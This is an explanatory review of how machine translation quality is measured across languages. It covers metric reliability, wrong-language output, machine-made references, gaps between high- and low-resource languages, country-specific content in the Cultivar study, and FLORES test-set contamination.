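A metric can rank translations well within each language even if its scores aren't comparable across languages. Alastruey and colleagues tested how well metrics rank translations in 144 translation directions. People had rated the translations for meaning, taking register (such as formality) and the surrounding paragraph into account. For each direction, the team computed the rank correlation between a metric's scores and the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the metric put the translations in the same order as people did. They called a language high-resource if it had at least 50 million sentence pairs and low-resource otherwise. The table gives each metric's best result among several settings.

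| Metric | High to high | Low to high | High to low | Low to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| chrF++ | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| xCOMET | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| MetricX | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| BLASER 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The learned metrics are somewhat less reliable when the source language is low-resource, and much less reliable when the target language is. A metric has to detect errors in the target text, which it can do only if it handles that language well. For example, training the team's own metric, BLASER 3, on ratings in 204 directions raised its correlation for translations into English to 0.65 in an earlier test, compared with 0.52 for MetricX. The training brought no gain for translations out of English (0.46 against 0.47). The test also favored BLASER 3, because part of its training data came from the same collection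 as the test.

chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words and word pairs, hardly changes from one column to the next. It is much worse than the learned metrics in high-resource languages, but between two low-resource languages it does as well as xCOMET. Counting characters requires no knowledge of the language beyond the reference.

Lavie and colleagues found another case where a metric worked better for less common languages. They compared two groups of language pairs from WMT 2025. In the first, which included translation from English into Estonian and Icelandic, annotators had ranked the human reference above every system. In the second (English into Russian, English into Chinese, and Czech into German), they had ranked it near the middle. chrF's agreement with people about which systems were better was 0.15 lower in the second group, apparently because the reference translations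 were worse, even though that group includes two of the world's best-resourced languages. With only eight pairs, this explanation is plausible but unproven.

A low correlation can also have causes outside the metric. In tests by Alastruey and colleagues, French into Zarma, a language of Niger, had one of the lowest correlations. Very few of the translations were good, and it is hard to rank texts that are nearly all bad. Metrics also make obvious mistakes in well-resourced languages. When an English translation of a Swedish sentence changed cucumbers to tomatoes, the metrics penalised it less than the rating guidelines required. The team also noticed that metrics tend to favour literal translations.

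### Output in the wrong language

Metrics also miss some failures that any speaker would spot at once. In an extreme case, metrics scored Russian text higher than real Kazakh in the tests by Kanojia and colleagues. They found the same fault on a smaller scale in Armenian, where 13 of 198 chosen documents were in Russian. Armenian has its own alphabet and is not closely related to Russian, so similarity can't be the reason. Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian all have a neighbouring language with much more training data.

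At WMT 2025, some systems showed subtler versions of this problem, writing Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well evaluators could identify catastrophic translations, which they defined as those a human annotator scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when an evaluator misses failures or raises false alarms.

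| Evaluator | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human annotator | 86 | 78 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 39 | 84 |
| Claude 4 | 73 | 61 | 77 |
| MetricX-25 | 49 | 37 | 77 |
| chrF | 17 | 36 | 80 |
| A control that sees only the source text | 8 | 18 | 76 |

The Arabic scores are all inflated because so many of the translations failed that even the control, which never sees a translation, scores 76. In Serbian, both LLMs did far better than chrF. In Bhojpuri, Claude 4 did too, but GPT-4.1 was barely ahead. The second human annotator beat both LLMs in both languages. The Serbian failures are also unusual. Serbian readers know both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, so they may fully understand a translation in the wrong one, and a metric that compares meanings has no basis for penalizing it.

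A fairly effective remedy, used by Alastruey and colleagues, is to multiply each metric's score by a language identifier's confidence that the text is in the right language. For translation from high-resource into low-resource languages, this raised the best correlation among reference-free metrics from 0.32 to 0.47. It made no difference between high-resource languages. The correction requires an accurate identifier. The one Kanojia and colleagues used mistook correct Indonesian for Malay, so their penalty lowered the scores of good translations. Scores published without such a correction may be too high for languages where systems sometimes produce a neighbouring language instead.

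### References that began as machine output

All metrics that use a reference also depend on where the reference came from. WMT (2026) announced that any references in its evaluation task would be machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. Correcting a draft is quicker than translating from scratch, which saves a great deal of money. Ten of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues describe had no human-made or human-corrected reference.

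People who correct a machine-translated draft to make a reference usually leave its acceptable parts alone. If the draft renders polenta into Chinese by its sound, *bōlúntǎ*, the editor will probably let it stand. Every system that makes the same choice then matches the reference, while a system that explains the dish scores lower. Systems related to the one that produced the draft gain in the same way, on ordinary vocabulary as well as on food.

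Scores are also harder to compare across languages because the references may be better in one language than in another. Kanojia and colleagues chose their references from the output of seven models. The references from GPT-5.5 and Gemini were as good as the strongest entrants' translations, but more than half of the references came from weaker open models. A metric that rewards closeness to a weak reference will lower a system's score when its translation is better than the reference.

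The change also makes it harder to tell why LLM judges overtook chrF on single passages between 2025 and 2026. Better judges are surely part of the reason, and apparently not only the largest ones. The 2026 findings paper by Lavie and colleagues, as listed in the programme on Machine Translate, is subtitled *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*. But the 2025 references were professional translations from scratch, and chrF did best where those were good. The 2026 results in *Hy-MT3* also use a different measure of agreement, so they don't show how much of chrF's fall is due to the references.

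### Which comparisons are safe

The safest comparison is between two systems that translate the same texts into the same language, scored with the same references and the same version of the metric, because any quirks the metric has in that language apply to both. Even then, a small lead may not be reflected in human ratings. Pooling 14 language pairs from 2025, Lavie and colleagues estimated that a lead of 3.0 points in BLEU, 2.8 in chrF or 0.017 in COMET-22 (a 2022 version of COMET) gives 80% confidence that human ratings would also show a significant difference. The threshold for any one language may be higher or lower.

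Even this comparison fails if one system's output is in the wrong language, if the reference was made from its output, or if its developers tuned it to the metric. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's agreement with human rankings of the systems rose from 0.71 to 0.77.

It is also reasonable to report how many languages one system beats another in, such as 40 out of 50. Averaging the scores over all 50 is riskier, because languages in which the metric's scores vary more have more influence on the result.

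Comparing one system's scores or improvements across two languages is not safe. In *XQ-MEval*, going from one error to five lowers the COMET score by 22 points for a French translation and 13 for a Sinhala one. A gain of 2 points in Sinhala may therefore be a larger improvement in quality than a gain of 3 in French.

Very large gaps are an exception. In the same data, the chrF scores of equally good translations never differ by more than 26 points between languages. The chrF++ score of Meta's own system falls from 61 for translation into high-resource languages to 13 for the least-resourced group, a drop of 48 points that differences of scale are unlikely to explain fully. For gaps of 5 or 10 points, people have to mark errors under the same rules in both languages to find out which one the system translates worse.

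## Differences between languages

Across the hundred or so languages that large companies support, the strongest systems now translate low-resource languages almost as well as high-resource ones, at least according to LLM judges. Smaller models still translate the low-resource languages in that group much worse, and most of the world's 7,000 languages have no system that can translate them.

### From ChatGPT to the models of 2026

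*ChatGPT MT* (Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues, 2023) compared an early version of ChatGPT with dedicated translation systems, mainly NLLB, on 204 languages from FLORES-200. ChatGPT came close to or beat these systems in some high-resource languages, but it did worse in 84% of the languages tested. It did especially badly in African languages.

Two years later, the best LLMs had overtaken NLLB even in some lower-resource languages. Kocmi and colleagues report that human annotators at WMT 2025 gave NLLB 75.6 out of 100 for English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. GPT-4.1 scored 82.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.9. In Icelandic, NLLB scored 24.1 and Gemini 77.6. The comparison puts NLLB at a disadvantage because it is a 2022 model built to translate single sentences, and the WMT passages run to about 100 words each.

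The Tencent team's tests from November 2026 cover many more languages. *Hy-MT3* uses texts from FLORES-200 to compare a main group of 33 languages with 64 lower-resource ones. The table gives GEMBA scores out of 100 for translation between each language and English, averaged over both directions.

| System | 33 main languages | 64 lower-resource languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 2.4 |
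| Gemini 4 Argon | 92.3 | 89.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.8 | 88.1 | 3.7 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 91.4 | 87.2 | 4.2 |
| Microsoft Translator | 87.5 | 78.4 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 86.8 | 65.7 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83.6 | 56.4 | 27.2 |

The two Gemma models, Google's smallest in this comparison, are within 10 points of Claude in the main languages and 25 to 34 points behind it in the lower-resource ones. Volcano Translator, an online service from ByteDance, has a gap of 32 points, though some of that may come from languages it does not offer, since an empty output counts as zero.

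These 64 languages are probably not typical of low-resource languages. Tencent's model supports 102 languages: the 33, these 64 and five others that the team tested separately. The lower-resource group therefore seems to consist of languages the company had chosen to support. FLORES-200 has also been public since 2022, so some of its sentences may be in the models' training data.

The scoring method is a bigger source of uncertainty. The five other languages and varieties are Tibetan, Uyghur, Cantonese, Mongolian in its traditional script and Kazakh in Arabic script, each paired with Mandarin. Under Tencent's own scoring method, GPT-6.1 Sol gets 92.1 for them, 2 points below its score for Chinese paired with the main languages. Under GEMBA, it gets 71.8, 19 points below the corresponding GEMBA score. Both methods use LLMs as judges and give them a reference translation.

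*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) gives a reason to distrust both figures. It compared four LLM judges with the people who scored WMT's 2025 translations. For Bhojpuri and Egyptian Arabic, the human scorers agreed with one another far more than the LLM judges agreed with them. Two of the four judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B, are also among the three that graded Tencent's translations.

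### What WMT's annotators found

At WMT 2025, people scored translations from English into 12 languages using ESA, and into Korean using MQM. The table shows ten of those 12, ordered by the best system's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in eight of these ten. The exceptions were Chinese, where a participant's system, Algharb, scored highest, and Egyptian Arabic, where GPT-4.1 did. IRB-MT is a participant's model with 12 billion parameters.

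| English into | Human translator | Best system | Claude 4 | IRB-MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 83.2 | 59.6 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 88.7 | 94.2 | 90.0 | 77.6 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 85.6 | 82.9 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 76.5 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 75.9 | 65.4 |
| Italian | none | 79.4 | 72.1 | 60.3 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 53.0 | 32.4 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 47.8 | 20.7 |
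| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 55.7 | 51.9 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.7 | not rated |

Kocmi and colleagues describe Bhojpuri and Maasai as the lowest-resource languages in the test, yet Bhojpuri has the highest score and Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, has the lowest. Italian, which has far more text than either, is near the bottom. The organisers warn against comparing scores across languages, partly because different people gave them. A paid online crowd rated the Bhojpuri translations, while the Icelandic annotators were translators with 3 to 25 years of experience.

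Comparisons of translation quality between languages can be unstable, even among high-resource languages. In a count by Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere, annotators looked for major errors in one system's translations of two WMT test sets, covering nine such languages. On the 2024 texts, Korean was the worst of the nine, with a major error in 30% of passages, compared with 23% for German. On the 2026 texts, Korean fell to 19% and German rose to 37%, the highest of the nine. The texts and some of the annotators differed between the two counts. A shortage of German text is unlikely to explain the German result.

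Comparing systems within a row of the WMT table is safer, because the same group of annotators scored every system in a language. In Chinese, Claude 4 was 1.5 points behind the best system and IRB-MT was 12 points behind. In Icelandic, the gaps were 30 and 57 points. Estonian was similar. The choice among leading models hardly mattered for someone translating into Chinese in 2025, but for Icelandic it could determine whether the translation was usable.

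Comparing the systems with human translations provides another check, though the quality of the human translations also varied. The Icelandic translator beat the best system by 10 points and the Estonian one by 4, while the best systems beat the human translations in Ukrainian, Chinese and Russian. Japanese does not fit the pattern, since it is a high-resource language but the human translation outscored the best system, 89.2 to 85.8.

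The Maasai scores are close to meaningless. Even the human translation scored under 10, and the annotators' scores on a shared set of translations correlated at only 0.17, compared with 0.85 for Bhojpuri. Either the human translation was very bad or the annotators rejected nearly everything, perhaps because they spoke a different dialect or expected a different spelling. The organisers call the machine translations largely unusable and note that systems often wrote Swahili, which many Maasai people speak but which belongs to a different language family. These results give no evidence that any system could translate into Maasai, but we can't tell from them how poor the machine translations were.

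WMT (2026) added three smaller languages to its 2026 competition: Northern Sámi, from the far north of Scandinavia, and Ladin and Ligurian, two Romance languages of Italy. Tencent's tests of the newest models on the WMT texts leave out all three. On the other 20 language pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol averages 81.7 under GEMBA and Claude Opus 5.5 averages 81.3. Published averages for these models can therefore be labeled "WMT26" and still omit some of the competition's smallest languages.

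### Beyond the first few hundred languages

NLLB covers 200 languages, about 3% of those in use. Alastruey and colleagues at Meta built two kinds of system to cover more. OMT-LLaMA is Meta's general model Llama 3, trained further on text in more than a thousand languages. The first part of OMT-NLLB turns a sentence into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning in any language, and the second part writes the translation from those numbers. OMT-NLLB translates from 1,600 languages but into only 250.

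To get enough text, the team combined public collections with back-translated sentences and sentence pairs that software had matched across websites. It also commissioned human translations for 108 languages with extremely little data. The models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters and translate at least as well as a general-purpose LLM with 70 billion.

By the team's count, the number of languages that models "understand sufficiently well" has grown from about 200 to over 400. Performance is better than trivial when translating from 1,600 languages, less than a quarter of the world's total, and into about 1,200. The team also says its models are close to solving the understanding half of the problem for all 1,600, which is hard to reconcile with a count of 400 unless "close" is meant loosely.

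The broadest test covered translation from English into 1,560 languages. It used Bible verses, since the Bible is one of the few texts translated into so many languages. The output of general-purpose models often bore no resemblance to the target language. Meta's OMT-LLaMA could write coherently in many more of the languages, but it is still far from good in most, as its very low chrF++ scores in the least-resourced languages indicate.

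### Into a language and out of it

The same models could often translate from a language that they could not write. An Italian speaker can similarly guess the meaning of much of an article in Ligurian from related words, names and context, but could not write the article. A model translating from Ligurian into English can miss a few words and still write a sensible sentence. When it translates into Ligurian, it has to choose every word, ending and spelling, and it may use Italian instead if its training data contained little Ligurian.

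One might suspect that English is simply an easy language to translate into. A study with equal amounts of data suggests otherwise. Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into It*, trained systems between English and other European languages on the same parliamentary speeches. They measured how much the source sentence helps a model predict the translation:

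help from the source = H(T) − H(T | S)

H(T) is the model's average uncertainty, in bits, about the target text without the source, and H(T | S) is its uncertainty with the source. Subtracting the second from the first removes the effect of some languages being harder to predict than others. By this measure, translation out of English worked better on average. So when models translate much better from a low-resource language into English than in the other direction, the likely reason is that they were trained on far more English text.

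Most published scores make this difference hard to see. Tencent's figures average translation into and out of English. If Claude Opus 5.5 translates into English equally well from both groups of languages, its average gap of 2.4 points means a gap of 4.8 points in translation out of English. The same calculation gives 42 points for Gemma 4 E4B. WMT does not test translation out of low-resource languages, because all 23 of its pairs for 2026 start from English, Czech or Chinese.

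The direction of translation affects who benefits. An aid agency can get the gist of messages in a language its model handles poorly, but the people who wrote them may get a reply they can't read.

### Pairs without English

Most translated text is translated from or into English, so a model that translates from Finnish into Korean was probably trained on few examples of that pair. Some services work around this by translating into English first, which can lose information. For example, French *tu* and *vous*, the familiar and polite words for "you", both become "you", and a system that then translates the English into German has to choose between *du* and *Sie* without that information.

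In *Hy-MT3*, the 33 main languages form 1,056 translation directions, 930 of which involve neither English nor Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5 averages 90.9 on these 930 under GEMBA, compared with 93.2 on pairs with English. GPT-6.1 Sol also scores about 2 points lower on them, while Gemma 4 E4B scores 6 points lower and Index-Translate-2B, a small dedicated translation model, scores 14 points lower.

Part of this loss may come from the test set, because the Finnish and Korean sentences are both translations from English. If the Finnish translator left something vague and the Korean translator did not, even a perfect translation of the Finnish will differ from the Korean reference, and the judge may count the difference as an error.

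The 2025 WMT results include three language pairs without English, and the strongest models did well on them. Gemini scored 92.9 from Czech into Ukrainian, which are related languages, and 90.7 from Czech into German. From Japanese into Chinese, it came second to the human translator. But all five languages have plenty of text. Tencent paired its 64 lower-resource languages only with English and Chinese, which leaves out the 4,032 directions among those 64. Neighbours who speak Hausa and Yoruba, for example, may well need one of these directions.

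### Amount of data

Comparing a model before and after its developers added languages gives the most direct evidence that data matters. Tencent's Hy-MT2 supported 38 languages, and its successor, Hy-MT3, supports 102. The table compares versions of the same size, again using GEMBA scores for language pairs that include English.

| Model | 33 main languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
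| Hy-MT2-30B-A3B | 90.9 | 67.4 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| Hy-MT2-1.8B | 83.7 | 30.1 |
| Hy-MT3-1.8B | 86.6 | 74.1 |

The gap in the larger model fell from 23 points to 4. The grammar, script and culture of the 64 languages were the same before and after, so none of them can have been an insurmountable obstacle. Tencent also changed other parts of the training, but general improvements should have raised the main languages' scores too. Those scores barely moved, although they had less room to rise. The remaining gap is three times as large in the smallest model as in the largest, which suggests that model size matters even with the right data.

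This does not show that every language needs the same amount of data. A language that resembles a well-resourced one may need much less.

### Distance in grammar and vocabulary

Training a model on one language helps it with related languages, because they share words and sentence structure. Gemini may have done so well at Bhojpuri because models are trained on a great deal of Hindi, which is related to Bhojpuri and uses the same script. But being related to widely used languages is not always enough. Icelandic is a Germanic language, like English and German, but it has kept many old word endings that they have lost, and both Claude 4 and IRB-MT did badly at it.

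Similarity between languages can also cause errors. In the 2025 competition, some translations into Marathi contained a lot of Hindi or were mostly Hindi. For Bhojpuri, the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* gives two systems almost identical chrF++ scores, 28.8 for Shy-hunyuan-MT and 28.9 for IRB-MT. But annotators gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 1.7 out of 100 and IRB-MT 59.6. Shy-hunyuan-MT may have written Hindi, which shares enough letter sequences with Bhojpuri to earn some points on chrF++.

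To measure the effect of distance between languages properly, researchers have to hold the amount of data constant. Birch, Osborne and Koehn (2008), in *Predicting Success in Machine Translation*, did roughly this for 110 pairs of European languages, using texts from the European Parliament. They looked at how much word order differed between the two languages, how complex the target language's word forms were and how closely the languages were related. Together these explained 75% of the variation in BLEU scores.

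That result predates neural translation and probably overstates the effect of grammar, since BLEU itself penalizes languages with many word endings. But every text came from the same parliament and dealt with the same business, so cultural differences can hardly have caused much of the variation.

### Script

A language's script can affect translation quality because of how a model divides text into tokens. A common English word is often a single token, but a word in a rare script may take one or even several tokens per letter. The model then has to get more predictions right to write one word. Alastruey and colleagues enlarged their models' vocabulary to 256,000 tokens partly for this reason.

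Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, which makes it useful for testing whether script affects translation quality. WMT tested both scripts in 2025. A researcher converted the Cyrillic translations into Latin letters, compared them with translations that systems had originally written in Latin letters, and found no major or systematic difference in quality. The script did affect whether systems followed instructions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 99.7% of its words in Latin letters when asked for Cyrillic, and ONLINE-B, an online service, wrote 98% of its words in Cyrillic when asked for Latin. Kocmi and colleagues report more mixing of scripts in the Cyrillic translations and suggest that more Serbian training text is in Latin letters.

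Cohere's tests on the 2026 WMT texts also show no general penalty for non-Latin scripts. An LLM judge gave 12 of 15 systems a higher average score for languages in non-Latin scripts than for Latin-script languages. Gemma 4 31B, for example, averaged 86.3 for non-Latin scripts and 74.9 for Latin. The Latin-script group probably includes Icelandic and Estonian, which would lower its average regardless of script. Serbian and the major Asian languages have plenty of text, though, so neither comparison rules out a penalty for a script that only one small language uses.

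### Cultural distance, and why regressions struggle to find it

Cultural distance could lower translation quality because a text may refer to things that readers of the target language do not have or have no word for. The English texts at WMT 2025 included newspaper opinion pieces and a piece of fan fiction. Readers in Rome are presumably familiar with more of the background these texts assume than readers in a Maasai village are.

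A language that is culturally far from English tends to differ from it in other ways too. Rich countries with many internet users produce more text. Many of them are in Europe, where languages are often related to English and written in the Latin alphabet. Shared institutions such as the European Parliament also produce paired translations. A Maasai translation could therefore be bad because of cultural distance, a shortage of text or paired translations, or the language's differences from English.

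The usual tool for separating causes is a regression, which fits an equation to the scores of many languages, such as:

quality = a + b₁ × log(data) + b₂ × linguistic distance + b₃ × script + b₄ × cultural distance + error

The number b₄ estimates how quality changes with cultural distance among languages that are alike in the other respects. There are few such languages to compare. If R² is the share of the variation in cultural distance that the other factors predict, the uncertainty of b₄ grows by a factor of

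1 / √(1 − R²)

If the other factors in a study predict its measure of culture with an R² of 0.9, the standard error of culture's estimated effect is about 3.2 times what it would be if the factors were unrelated. A study of 200 languages would then estimate that effect about as precisely as a study of 20 languages with unrelated factors. Related languages also tend to get similar scores, so 200 languages amount to fewer than 200 independent cases.

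Collecting more languages would not fix bad measurements. Researchers often use the number of Wikipedia articles to estimate how much text a language has, but a computer program wrote most of the millions of articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. If the errors in the measure of data are correlated with culture, some of the effect of data will appear in the regression as an effect of culture. Measures of cultural distance usually compare countries, so there is no obvious value for Spanish or Arabic, each spoken in about twenty countries. Holding data constant can also hide a real effect of culture. If cultural distance reduces the amount of paired text because people seldom translate between societies that have little contact, the resulting errors will appear as an effect of data.

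Robinson and colleagues found that, of the language features they analysed, the amount of available text was the most important predictor of ChatGPT's performance relative to the dedicated systems. This is good evidence that data matters, and it fits the later results. It doesn't explain why African languages did so badly, because most of them have little text and are also unrelated to English.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of cultural distance on differences in translation quality between languages. Judging by Japanese, the effect on average scores seems modest when data is plentiful. Japan is culturally far from the English-speaking countries, and Japanese has an unrelated grammar and a different script, yet Gemini scored 85.8 for Japanese and only 77.6 for Icelandic. This comparison is shaky because the two languages had different annotators. Average scores can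 also hide cultural errors. If 2% of the words in a text name something tied to a culture, a system could get all of them wrong without losing many points.

### Whether the gap is closing

People who expect the gap to close can point to how fast it has narrowed. In 2023 a leading LLM translated most languages worse than dedicated systems did. Three years later, the strongest LLMs score within 4 points of their high-resource results on 64 lower-resource languages. A developer that set out to add those languages got almost as close with one new version of its model. The improvement isn't confined to the largest and most expensive systems. The smaller Tencent models gained even more, and Meta doubled its count of well-understood languages with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

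The argument that differences in quality will persist mostly concerns the languages that these results leave out. A language generally appears in a table like Tencent's because it has a test set and a company has decided to support it, and both are more likely if it already has a fair amount of text. Larger models trained on the same web pages may not help the other languages much, because few of those pages are written in them. Alastruey and colleagues point out that the text that does exist is disproportionately religious or formal. A model trained on it might translate a psalm adequately but fail on everyday text such as a bus timetable. Back-translation also needs some genuine text in the language.

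Both sides are right, but about different languages. For roughly the first hundred languages, the gap has nearly closed in the best systems, and the main question is how soon cheap and free systems will catch up. For the rest, Meta's results show real progress in understanding the languages but much less in writing them. Faster progress there will probably depend on people producing new text, as translators did for Meta's 108 languages. The picture is considerably better if we count speakers instead of languages, since most people speak at least one of the first hundred.

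## The same language, with content from different countries

*Cultivar* (August 2026) offers the most direct test so far of whether the country a text is about affects translation quality, because it changes the country but keeps the language and sentence structure the same.

### Rewriting FLORES for 27 locales

The team took 200 sentences from FLORES, each with at least two named entities. They skipped topics such as medicine, where the names are much the same everywhere. GPT-5.5 then rewrote each sentence, together with its English version, for a given locale. For example, a sentence about a senator's speech in Boston might become one about a minister's speech in Toa Payoh, a district of Singapore. The new sentences had to be plausible but didn't have to be true.

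One annotator per locale checked the results. Each spoke both languages and lived or had lived in the country. On average, the annotators kept 70% of GPT-5.5's versions unchanged, edited 28% and restored the original in under 2% of cases. But the annotator for Hindi sentences about Germany edited 198 of the 200, while the one for Filipino sentences about the Philippines changed 7.

The team then had 32 open-weight models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, translate the original and rewritten sentences into English. The test therefore leaves out GPT, Claude and Gemini. For each model and locale, the researchers calculated a difference score:

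Δ = score on the rewritten sentences − score on the original sentences

The score is either chrF or spBLEU, a version of BLEU, and each set of sentences has its own English reference. Δ measures how much the change of country affects a model's score, not how well the model translates. SmolLM-1.7B has a Δ of almost exactly zero because it translates both sets equally badly, scoring about 4 BLEU on each.

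### Four versions of the same Chinese sentences

Two countries are easiest to compare within one language, because both difference scores start from the same originals. Averaged over the 32 models, Chinese sentences about the United States scored 0.92 BLEU above the originals, and those about Singapore scored 4.29 below them:

(US − original) − (Singapore − original) = 0.92 − (−4.29) = 5.21

The original score cancels out, so the models scored 5.21 BLEU higher on the American sentences than on the Singaporean ones. The table shows Δ for the three languages with versions for more than one country.

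| Language | Country in the text | Δ in BLEU | Δ in chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | United States | +0.92 | +1.11 |
| Chinese | United Kingdom | −1.03 | −0.52 |
| Chinese | China | −1.51 | −1.06 |
| Chinese | Singapore | −4.29 | −2.22 |
| Hindi | United States | +1.38 | +1.36 |
| Hindi | India | +1.00 | −0.76 |
| Hindi | Germany | −0.28 | −1.31 |
| German | Germany | +0.02 | −1.25 |
| German | Switzerland | −1.97 | −2.31 |

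In Hindi, the American sentences score only 0.38 higher than the Indian ones in BLEU, but 2.12 higher in chrF. The annotator restored 34 of the 200 originals in the American set, probably because many were already about the United States, and this may have narrowed the gap. With 200 sentences per locale, the choice of names could easily produce a difference of half a point.

### Whether the models favour the United States

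The researchers attribute the higher scores for American content to the training data, and they think the bias holds regardless of the language. In both languages that have an American version, that version comes first, even though neither language is official in the United States. These two versions also have the highest chrF difference scores of all 27 locales. The comparison with Britain is especially informative because both countries are foreign to most Chinese readers, and a model has to recover both American and British names from Chinese characters. The American sentences still scored almost 2 BLEU higher.

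This evidence covers only two languages, though, and scores for some other countries rose when they should have fallen if the models simply knew less about Africa. Malagasy sentences about Madagascar scored 2.53 BLEU above the originals, the largest gain of any locale, and Yoruba sentences about Nigeria gained 1.48.

They are weak evidence against a bias, however, because the English references changed as well. The spBLEU metric splits a long name such as Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, into several fragments. Malagasy and English spell the name the same way, so a model that copies it gets every fragment right, which can raise the score even if the rest of the sentence is no better.

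Changing the names also changed how hard they are to translate. The surname spelled Chen in mainland China is often spelled Tan in Singapore, where many families use spellings based on southern Chinese languages. The Chinese character is the same, so a human translator would have to look the person up, and a model that writes "Minister Chen" loses points. Some of the 5.21-point gap is therefore probably due to difficulty rather than bias. *Cultivar* has no scores for human translators on the same sentences, so we can't tell how much.

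Fame is another possible cause. GPT-5.5 chose most of the names, and if it picked presidents for the American sentences and backbenchers for the Singaporean ones, the test partly measures how famous they are. German sentences about Switzerland also scored 2 BLEU lower than those about Germany. In both Chinese and German, the models did better on the larger of the two countries where the language is official. If models tend to do better on places that people write more about, that would explain both this pattern and the American results.

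*Cultivar* also includes a count of errors. A native Chinese speaker read ten models' translations of the Chinese sentences about China, Britain and the United States, but not those about Singapore.

| Type of error | China | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 133 | 171 | 131 |
| Chinese names in Latin letters | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Idioms and cultural expressions | 10 | 1 | 1 |
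| Numbers and units | 14 | 22 | 5 |
| General errors | 66 | 85 | 62 |
| Total | 277 | 279 | 199 |

Translations of Chinese content contain 39% more errors than translations of American content, mostly because of 54 mistakes in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, which only the sentences about China require. Without these mistakes, the totals are 223 for Chinese content and 199 for American content, and the numbers of other named-entity errors are almost identical. The pinyin mistakes are still real failures. Pinyin follows fixed rules, so a competent translator would find it easier to spell a Chinese name than to recognise an American one written in Chinese characters. But these mistakes aren't evidence that the models know more about the United States.

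The British sentences do provide such evidence. They caused 80 more errors than the American ones, though none in pinyin. Half of the extra errors are in named entities, and another 17 are in numbers and units, such as the pound, which can be money or a weight.

The American advantage disappears in the larger models. Adding up the counts by size gives:

| Models | China | United Kingdom | United States |
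|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models with 2 to 9 billion parameters | 250 | 248 | 168 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 7 | 11 |

The two largest models made no fewer errors on American content than on Chinese content, though with about ten errors per cell and a single reader, a small advantage could have gone undetected. The seven smaller models made about 80 fewer errors on the American sentences than on either of the other sets, so they account for nearly all of the advantage in the totals. This is consistent with a difference in knowledge, since small models store fewer names and probably keep the most common ones. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, that small open models translate Chinese, and perhaps Hindi, better when the text is about the United States.

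A second test also found that content from a language's own country can be harder. *ATD-Trans* (Higashiyama, Ouchi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on translating Japanese travel blogs into English. The models had more trouble with places in Japan than with places overseas. Japanese writers usually spell foreign place names by sound, while the name of a small Japanese town is written in characters that even a Japanese person may not know how to read, so the difficulty of reading the names could explain much of this. But models with extra training in Japanese did better, which suggests that some of the problem is missing knowledge that developers can supply.

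### Two models that lost nine points

Most models in *Cultivar* gained or lost less than 2.3 BLEU when the country changed. The two exceptions are Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, which lost 8.87, and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a translation model from ByteDance, which lost 9.68. They had the two highest scores on the original sentences, ahead of models ten times their size, and were still second and third on the rewritten ones.

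The models may have been trained on FLORES, but they weren't repeating its original sentences word for word. The researchers counted how many of the words removed from the English references during rewriting still appeared in the translations. The figure was 1.0% for Aya Expanse and 1.2% for Seed-X, against an average of 0.9%.

The models may still have picked up the style of FLORES. In the count of Chinese errors, Seed-X made 61 and Qwen3.5-9B made 54, yet Seed-X scored 5 to 9 BLEU points higher, depending on the country. Seed-X may have learned to phrase its English like the FLORES references. The rewritten sentences keep the structure of the originals, so this phrasing would inflate Seed-X's score on them too, and the 9.68-point drop may understate the problem.

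*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests Bloomz, a model whose developers included FLORES in its training data. Bloomz scored 40 to 90 BLEU when translating FLORES into eight languages, but close to zero when translating other English texts into three of them, Malayalam, Odia and Tamil. It had memorised the target sentences and could often reproduce them even from a paraphrase of the source.

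The contamination also spread between languages. The team trained a Llama model on FLORES sentences paired only with English until it had memorised them. Its BLEU score then rose by up to 16 points in translation directions it had not trained on, while its COMET score mostly fell. A developer who trains on a few FLORES languages can therefore distort the scores for many other language pairs.

Tan and colleagues also replaced the names in the source sentences, as *Cultivar* does. Bloomz lost 10 to 20 BLEU when they replaced every name, but a Llama model with no reported FLORES training also lost about 10. The Llama model probably lost points because they kept the original references, which penalize correct translations of the new names. *Cultivar* has new references, and the same Llama model gained 1.4 BLEU on it, which makes the losses of Aya Expanse and Seed-X more suspicious.

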